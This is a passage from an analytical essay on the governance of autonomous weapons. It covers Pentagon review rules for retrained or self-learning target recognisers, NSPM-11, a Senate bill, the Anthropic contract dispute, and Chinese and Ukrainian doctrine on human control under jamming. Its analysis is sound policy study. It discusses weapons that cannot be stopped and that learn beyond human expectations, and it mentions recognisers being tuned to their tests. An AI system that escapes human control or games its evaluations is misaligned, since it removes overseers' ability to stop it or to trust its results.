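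Officials facing such losses could ask for a waiver, but it would be easier to write the first approval to cover a range of updates. For example, it could allow any retraining against visual decoys and camouflage, provided that the drone still attacks only tanks in open country and that each version mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks. If a new version makes no mistakes on about 3,000 independent pictures of civilian vehicles, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it meets that limit in scenes like those in the test. A computer could run the test in minutes, but engineers would need new pictures regularly, or they might tune the recogniser to the test.

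Updates that each look minor may also add up to a substantial change. Suppose each retraining has a 2 percent chance of changing the recogniser's answer on any given test picture, and answers never change back. After 17 rounds, about 29 percent of the answers would differ from those of the approved version (1 − 0.98¹⁷ ≈ 0.29). On paper, the clause handles this fairly well, because its baseline is the version that officials approved, not the previous update.

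It is much less clear how the clause would apply to a recogniser that learns in flight. If "system algorithms" means the recogniser's learning rule, that rule never changes, and one approval could cover anything the recogniser later learns. If it means the network's internal numbers, the drone might need a new review while still in flight. Officials could avoid both results by approving only changes within tested bounds, which would rule out open-ended adaptation.

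The clause therefore restrains weapons that adapt on their own more than it restrains frequent retraining by people, as long as officials apply it seriously. Those officials decide what counts as "substantially" different, and the directive doesn't require them to publish their decisions. A department in a hurry may rarely need the waiver, because it can write broad approvals or call its changes minor.

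### Faster adoption under NSPM-11

President Trump increased the pressure on the department to move quickly when he signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum on AI, on 5 June 2026. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and made faster adoption of AI the first of its four policy "pillars". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

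The White House's main reasons were competition and bureaucracy, neither of which depends on drones being jammed. In the memorandum, it blames earlier administrations for slowing adoption and making the military dependent on single vendors while competitors built their own autonomous technology. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet, also cites "surging demand" for AI. The second pillar, "adaptation", refers to customising commercial and open-source AI for military use, not to weapons that change during a mission.

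The memorandum comes closer to the countermeasures argument in one sentence, which requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. The drafters were probably thinking mainly of vendors, because they suggested "contractual clauses" as a means, and contracts can't stop an enemy from jamming. Taken literally, though, the requirement would rule out any AI-equipped drone that an enemy can stop by jamming its radio, and would favour weapons that need no radio link.

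The memorandum requires military AI to be robust and controllable, but it also tells agencies to prioritize research on both qualities, so the White House evidently does not think engineers have fully achieved them. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise Directive 3000.09, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The revised directive was therefore due a month before the proposed test methods, although the Pentagon could take those methods into account in the annual reviews that the memorandum also requires.

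Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued against this haste in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing allied troops or civilians in a host country, so that the country would restrict or revoke US access to its bases. Gallego treats countermeasures as a reason for more testing, the opposite of what the five-step argument predicts. Senator Mike Rounds instead stressed competition, telling NOTUS that policy has to account for adversaries' new capabilities because "we're going to have to be able to respond".

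There appears to be no public report of a revised directive as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without announcing it. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best guide, and nobody outside the government can tell whether pressure for speed has changed the rule on new reviews or the waiver.

### The Senate's attempt to write human judgment into law

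Congress could make parts of the directive harder to rewrite. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The language largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

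The draft is more specific than the directive about what operators need. It would require supervision by a human operator, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

Jamming makes some of these requirements hard to meet. An operator can't take manual control of a drone over a jammed link. A timer that makes the drone break off might count as a way to end an attack, but hardly as manual control. A one-way drone also destroys its own records when it explodes, unless it has already transmitted them. If the bill became law as drafted, the Pentagon would have to interpret these requirements loosely or give up some weapons meant for jammed areas.

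Liang attributes the senators' interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, so countermeasures were not their main concern. The committee also endorsed autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A less detailed House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate language would become law, and NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not reached the Senate floor. Neither account shows whether the provisions were still under consideration in December.

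Any such law would also need people to enforce it. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the administration had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a related office, which oversees responsible military AI, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI at that time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office.

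That office doesn't conduct the senior reviews of weapons, and the services do most of the work of applying the guidelines. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials told the watchdog that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition and systems for seeing through camouflage, both areas where an enemy will look for weaknesses.

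### The dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI can also restrict how the military uses it. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

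The Pentagon's demand would not by itself have put Claude into a weapon, because Directive 3000.09 and its senior reviews would still have applied. The dispute was about who sets the limits, since the department can waive or rewrite its own reviews but can't waive a restriction that a company has written into a contract. NSPM-11, which doesn't name Anthropic, later directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows and with exceptions of up to a year.

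Jamming has little to do with this dispute. A model as large as Claude runs in data centres, so a small drone could use it in flight only over a link that an enemy might jam. The software that Russian drones use to recognise targets is reportedly based on free software, which no vendor's contract restricts. In the military use of Claude that NOTUS describes, the attraction is speed and volume, and the model reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks on Iran in 24 hours.

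The GAO report shows how much the department's idea of responsible AI has changed. Since 2020, the department's ethical principles have required AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. Its January 2026 strategy added that responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The older principles remain in the directive, but under the new strategy, vendor safeguards that may limit lawful military uses are an obstacle to responsible AI.

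### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's plans for a new command grew during 2026. In April he told a House committee about a smaller headquarters inside an existing command, because drones are "so central to the future of warfare", according to the defence news site DefenseScoop. By September he planned a separate command under a four-star officer. He complained that the pace of war was "changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

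The stated problem is therefore slow purchasing. In an internal memo of 30 November, the command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities to operationalize adaptation" while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement does not call for weapons that change themselves. Countermeasures are at most an implied reason, since an enemy's new jammers and decoys are part of why war moves so fast.

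*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team planned to confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and to choose a commander by 7 January. A new command like this needs authorisation from Congress, but if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo.

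Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons could qualify for the directive's exemptions if an operator supervises them, so buying them faster needn't weaken the senior reviews.

Control over testing could matter more. DefenseScoop reported that a proposal for a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems included special authorities over testing and evaluation. If the Autonomous Warfare Command receives similar powers, a retrained recogniser could reach troops sooner, but the people under pressure to deliver it would also help decide whether it was ready.

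## Chinese and Ukrainian doctrine on autonomy

Ukraine has stricter rules on autonomous weapons than China, even though its army has to cope with jamming every day. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) prepares for a war in which both sides attack each other's communications, but it has not fought a major war since 1979. Ukraine's defence ministry reportedly requires a person to verify targets, whereas China would accept weapons with a high degree of autonomy as long as people can stop them. Jamming alone therefore does not decide how much autonomy a military allows. However, Ukraine has tested a drone in Crimea that its own rule seems to forbid.

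### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese theorists divide the history of war into stages according to what wins wars in each. NIDS (2022), a Japanese defence research institute, summarises the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The book names three elements of warfare: materials, energy and information. In "mechanized" warfare, an army wins by using materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. Advances in communications technology then made information more important.

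China's 2002 defence white paper said war was moving toward "informationization". According to War on the Rocks, Chinese military writers argued for years afterward about what this meant, and the resulting doctrine put control of information at the centre of operations. They are now having a similar argument about the next stage, "intelligentized" warfare.

The new term is still vague. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organisation CNA, surveyed 52 articles that media affiliated with the Chinese party, government and army published between 2017 and 2020. Most of the writers did not define the term explicitly, but described a new and advanced stage of warfare based on AI and autonomy. In 2023, articles in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, discussed using AI to understand the battlefield, make decisions and influence what people think, as well as in unmanned weapons.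 A Chinese officer who calls for intelligentized forces may therefore want faster staff work more than a drone that picks its own targets.

Chinese leaders want these forces mainly to catch up with the United States. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to speed up, and that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". This fits the claim that competition drives autonomy, but an army trying to overtake a stronger rival would want AI even if jamming did not exist.

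### Lost links, deception and central command

China came closest to connecting autonomy with countermeasures in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the UN weapons talks. China wrote that the main purpose of autonomy is to reduce dependence on "human and external resources" and to improve adaptability and survival on the battlefield. It did not mention jamming, but radio links and satellite navigation signals are external resources that an enemy can cut off.

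PLA writers also worry about enemy interference with their own AI. The 2023 *PLA Daily* articles listed bad data, malfunctions, manipulation by an adversary and loss of human control among the risks. Defcros News' *China's War Planners View AI as a New Tool for Deception*, a second-hand account from November 2025, describes exercises that include an adversary's tricks. The exercises teach commanders when to trust an AI's output and when to take manual control, which is possible only while the link works. The article adds that companies are making camouflage that hides several kinds of signature at once and vendors are delivering jammers. This is thin evidence about Chinese procurement, and it is more about defeating an enemy's machines than giving China's own machines more freedom.

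The PLA's preference for central control may affect its use of autonomous weapons more than its theories about AI do. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) considered the PLA unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons because it is reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom. Unpredictable software is also politically awkward for the PLA because it is the armed wing of the Communist Party. A chatbot in China was taken offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Party.

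Swope reasoned that soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can carry on, so machines should be able to do the same. This argument is weaker for an army that doesn't trust its soldiers to improvise, because it has less reason to want machines that do. But the same distrust could make a simpler machine attractive. A drone with a fixed target list does exactly what its programmers specified, so it is more predictable than a platoon that has lost radio contact. The PLA could therefore be comfortable with machines that select targets but quite uncomfortable with machines that improvise.

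Kania's other reason for expecting restraint was that AI was still too "nascent and brittle" to be useful, which is much less true now than in 2018. A 2011 dictionary of PLA terms already defined an artificially intelligent weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. This definition fairly describes machine target selection and covers far more weapons than Chinese diplomats have proposed to ban.

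### The five traits of an "unacceptable" weapon

China's position at the UN has shifted several times. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. Its April 2018 position paper did not repeat this support, but within days its delegation announced that China wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) questioned the delegation and reported that China's support did not extend to banning their development or production. Kania points out that on the day of the announcement the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use alone would have allowed the contest.

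In 2022 China again suggested a legal instrument like the one on blinding lasers. It proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have five traits, which China had already used in 2018, in almost the same words, to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general:

1. *Lethality*, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it.
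2. *Autonomy*, meaning that no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
3. *Impossibility of termination*, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. *Indiscriminate killing*, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. *Evolution*, meaning that it learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

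The fifth trait is very close to open-ended adaptive agency, for which American policy has no term. The legal instrument that China proposed would cover only weapons with "all of the five characteristics", and this rule bans very little when applied to some real and imagined weapons. Although China first appears to be the one major power that would outlaw the kind of weapon the five-step argument predicts, its proposal would not ban a weapon for having the fifth trait alone.

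| Weapon | No human control during the task | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Molniya without a radio | Yes | Yes | No, it looks for set objects | No | No |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, if the account is true | Yes | Yes | Probably | No evidence | No |
| Drone that learns in flight, with an operator who can abort | No | No | No | Yes | No |
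| Drone that learns in flight, without a radio, and attacks only tanks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same drone with no limit on targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five weapons are lethal, so the table leaves that trait out. China would not prohibit open-ended agency as such. The ban would not cover a weapon that invented its own tactics and rewrote its own recogniser if it had a working off switch or could tell a tank from a bus. More troublingly, the ban would not cover the Bakhmut quadcopters, because nobody has suggested that they learned anything, even though their developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that "everything it sees will be killed".

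Few armies would want the weapon in the last row, since it might attack their own troops. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China would therefore give up very little by signing a treaty on these terms.

China's wording leaves some room for a broader reading, so it could later accept a longer list of banned weapons. It wrote that the basic characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, and encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. In its 2025 UN statements, however, China still required a weapon to have every trait, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a legal analysis by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute. Mako argues that this narrow threshold protects a wide range of weapons China is developing.

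*China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed members of the Chinese delegation and report that the diplomats do not consider the definition narrow. The diplomats expected technology to make weapons with no human oversight possible soon, especially in the United States. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that China would ban something imaginary, but it doesn't explain why a weapon without human oversight should also have to be indiscriminate to be banned.

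Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* describes a simpler test that seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed in 2022. Countries would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. A weapon could be illegal under this test without being indiscriminate or able to learn. But the test also has a loophole, because a commander who launches an uncontrollable drone under proper orders is still part of a chain of command.

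### "Acceptable" weapons under jamming

China's rules for acceptable weapons exclude more weapons than its ban does. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". They must also comply with the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

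Taken literally, "at any time" is stricter than American policy, which allows an approved autonomous weapon to keep searching after it loses contact. Nobody can suspend a drone over a jammed link, so a drone that keeps going without one does not qualify as acceptable. Yet it counts as unacceptable only if it is also indiscriminate and evolving. The Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia and almost any other weapon built to keep choosing targets under jamming fall between the two categories, and a rule would matter most for these weapons.

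An army could respect the literal wording by making each drone abort when it loses contact, but it would lose many hits. It could also argue that a timer set before launch is a way of suspending the attack, or that the human involvement it provided was appropriate in the circumstances. China has left room for such arguments, since it wants countries to choose their own measures "based on their own national situation", taking account of confrontation on the modern battlefield and other factors.

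Mako thinks China's position is more consistent with having a human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can intervene, than with requiring a human to approve every strike. Jamming can prevent that supervisor from intervening.

Outsiders have little chance of finding out how the PLA interprets its own standard. China has joined the treaty that obliges states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but Mako finds that China reveals very little about its reviews. Other major powers are similarly secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building. Someone watching a video of a Chinese test or exercise could not tell whether a drone was programmed to keep searching or to fly home when it loses its link.

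### Geneva and the Trump–Xi talks

China supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. In November 2025 it abstained on a UN resolution calling for faster work on the issue. The resolution had the support of 156 states, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

A year later, states met in Geneva to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. An earlier draft had mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but those words were removed during the last night.

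Both China and Ukraine had expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. China's willingness is weak evidence of restraint, because China has asked for a treaty that would ban almost nothing it might want to build. Ukraine had more at stake, because many of the stricter treaties under discussion could have restricted the weapon it was testing.

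Presidents Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen in the same week. Bot Mutiny reports that US delegates in Geneva said the two had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, although the United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

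China's account of the talks was more general. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China used the same phrase in 2022 to describe acceptable weapons, so repeating it doesn't show that China has narrowed what it would permit. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

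Even Bessent's version leaves open how much human involvement is required. A commander who launches a drone to search for tanks in a jammed area has been involved in a military decision. If that is enough, neither country has promised to change how its weapons behave after launch. Requiring a person to approve each target would be a major commitment, and the leaders would presumably have put it in writing.

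### Ukraine's rule on who chooses the target

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on fully autonomous targeting "at the final stage". "Interception" suggests that the rule applies to drones that shoot down other drones, whereas "targeting" would also cover attacks on ground targets.

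UNITED24 Media adds that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the ministry gives instructions to its forces but, unlike the Pentagon, has not settled who approves a new weapon, when officials may grant exceptions and what happens after a major software update. Such instructions are easier to change than a published policy, and outsiders are less likely to notice the change.

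*Verifying* a target also requires less of a person than selecting one. A pilot who searches a road and picks a lorry chooses the target, while someone shown a lorry that software has found only has to agree. Ukraine's rule appears to permit both. Ukrainian forces also use terminal guidance widely, so verification before the drone locks on would have to satisfy the rule, even though nobody may be able to stop the drone afterwards.

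Under the rule, an operator still designates each interceptor's target when the link is good. The company SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that could launch automatically once radar detects an attack. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step, and he wants the ministry to change its rules. If all 64 needed approval within about a minute, a person would have about one second for each and could become a bottleneck.

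According to the public record, Ukraine's weapons have changed much more since 2022 than its rule has. Early in the full-scale war, pilots flew small attack drones by radio until impact. Meduza reported in August 2026 that both armies had used machine vision at scale only to finish attacks on targets an operator had already chosen, which is compatible with the rule. But Ukraine has also tried out a drone in Crimea that chooses targets without any radio connection, in strikes that endanger anyone near the target. These strikes break the rule unless the ministry exempts tests or treats the choice of an area as verification.

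### Why Fedorov wants autonomous weapons

Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister from January to July 2026, wanted to go much further than the rule allows. In May he said that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them will be protected, Kramer reports in *Enter the killer robots*. He expects robots to do all the fighting eventually, leaving no people in the strip of land along the front where drones now kill anyone who moves.

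Fedorov's main argument is about saving soldiers. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and he thinks sensors, drones and automatic gun turrets could replace most front-line infantry. He told Kramer that the share of the weapons budget going to drones and other new technology rose from 60 to 90 percent while he was minister. He also wanted to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 a month to more than 50,000, and to intercept at least 95 percent of incoming drones and missiles. An army short of people would struggle to meet these targets if every drone needed its own crew.

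Competition with Russia is another official reason. When the ministry opened its combat videos to AI developers in March, it said it had to improve AI targeting to keep up, according to *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026). Jamming is not among the reasons that Kramer reports from either interview with Fedorov. The people who build and fly the drones mention jamming far more often. A head of testing at The Fourth Law told NPR that AI drones are useful because they are hard to jam. Jamming may well explain why Ukrainian engineers began adding autonomy, but Fedorov, the minister who wanted the most autonomy, cited other needs that a jam-proof radio would not have met.

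The comparison with nuclear weapons is also doubtful. Nuclear weapons deter because a few can destroy a country and very few states have them. Autonomous drones are cheap, and Russia already has some.

Fedorov's aides said that Ukraine's AI for now mostly identifies military equipment and not soldiers, a limit that doesn't appear in the reported rule. But the ministry's library of more than 5 million annotated videos includes footage of people running or hiding as drones close in, so developers may have material for teaching a drone to hunt individuals. Software that attacks only tanks can't mistake a surrendering soldier for a fighting one, although it may still kill the crew. China has asked the UN experts to treat attacks on equipment separately from attacks on people.

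Some Ukrainian generals called Fedorov's ideas fanciful or naive, though front-line brigades often welcomed new technology. Zelensky dismissed him in July and, after protests, also dismissed the top general Fedorov had feuded with. The reasons Kramer reports are political rivalry, disagreements over strategy and the interests of arms contractors. None concerns human control, so Fedorov's dismissal doesn't show that Ukraine decided to be more cautious.

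The ministry lost several of its enthusiasts over Fedorov's dismissal. The drone and electronic warfare expert Serhii Beskrestnov said he would no longer help it, and another adviser, Serhii Sternenko, also left, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026). Fedorov said that his dismissal might slow the changes but could not stop them. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in September he launched a private venture that combines investment, production and research and aims to replace people on the battlefield. He can now promote autonomous weapons as a businessman, but officials will still decide whether Ukrainian forces may use them without a person verifying the target.

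### Zelensky's warning and the debate about justification

Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that there could be a real chance of AI as well as people making battlefield decisions as early as 2027. Korrespondent.net's *Зеленський в ООН* (2026) reports that he wanted peace before then. ZN.ua's *Зеленський: мир потрібен до того, як ШІ почне сам вирішувати долю війни* (2026) reports that he also warned about autonomous weapons already being tested on Ukrainians.

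Two months earlier, Fedorov had disclosed that Ukraine was testing such a weapon against Russian-held territory. The two positions are compatible, because a government can sincerely want the war to end before machines decide who dies and still build those machines in case it doesn't. The official account, the President of Ukraine's *Putin Is “Patient Zero”* (2026), shows that Zelensky's speech was mainly a call to stop Russia. He offered the danger of AI as a reason to end the war quickly.

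Commentators disagree about whether Ukraine needs to justify its use of autonomous weapons. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that this will always clash to some extent with international law. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, answered that states need clarity about what they may do. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, which makes such weapons, defended them to NPR by saying that worry about destructive weapons goes back to fire and steel, and that a human decides how to use any tool.

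Hoskins's remark is a good prediction of how states behave but a poor legal argument. The laws of war bind a defender as much as an aggressor, so being attacked doesn't permit Ukraine to use weapons that can't tell soldiers from civilians. Ukraine also regards Crimea as its own territory, so a drone that picks the wrong target there may kill Ukrainian citizens who had no say in the test.

Necessity can still justify a good deal if less risky methods don't work. Terminal guidance easily meets this condition. A drone that chooses its own targets is harder to justify where a fibre-optic cable or a locked tracker would do, though the case is stronger against convoys deep behind Russian lines. Necessity does little to justify a weapon that learns by itself, since Ukraine can update the software between missions. Azhnyuk's comparison with fire and steel works better for a tracker that a pilot has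 aimed than for software that decides what to aim at.

Hoskins calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. If so, Ukraine's verification rule protects civilians less than it seems to. But the Israeli personnel and West Point cadets in recent experiments often distrusted AI, so deference is not inevitable. A pilot with two seconds to approve a blurred picture may behave very differently from one who has watched a road for ten minutes, and Ukraine's rule, as reported, does not distinguish between them.

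### The two doctrines at each level of autonomy

China's column in the table relies on its 2022 working paper, and Ukraine's column relies on press reports of the ministry's rule. PLA commanders' orders may be stricter or looser than the policy Chinese diplomats describe to the UN.

| Level | China | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Permits it, and wants the UN to treat it separately from autonomy. Leaves unsaid what a weapon should do when its link fails. | Permits it. Leaves the same question unanswered. |
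| Terminal guidance | Permits it, if people can suspend the attack at any time. Leaves unsaid whether this applies in the final seconds, or under jamming. | Permits it in practice, after a person has chosen the target. Leaves unsaid whether the pilot must be able to abort. |
| Machine target selection | Permits it under human control and the laws of war. Leaves unsaid what happens to a weapon that nobody can recall but that is not indiscriminate. | Forbids it without human verification, at least for interceptors. Leaves unsaid how the Crimea tests fit, and whether choosing an area is enough. |
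| Open-ended adaptive agency | Would forbid it only in a lethal weapon that is also uncontrolled, unstoppable and indiscriminate. Requires others to stay under human control. | Has no reported rule on learning. Verification would limit what the weapon attacks, but not how it changes. |

Ukraine's experience supports a modest version of the claim that war weakens limits on autonomy. The ministry has kept its rule through more than four years of full-scale war, yet it has tested a weapon that appears to break it. In the two countries' public statements, neither military asks for weapons that revise themselves in flight. China describes that ability as dangerous, and Fedorov plans for many cheap machines that can fight without a pilot, but fixed software could control those machines.

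Both doctrines are weakest when a drone in flight has lost contact with its operator, a situation that jamming makes common. One sentence in each could settle what the drone may do then, for example by adopting the Pentagon's rule that a semi-autonomous weapon may finish an attack on a chosen target but not search for another. Ukraine could adopt this rule and keep the terminal guidance its pilots depend on, but it would have to stop the Crimea tests or acknowledge that they are an exception.
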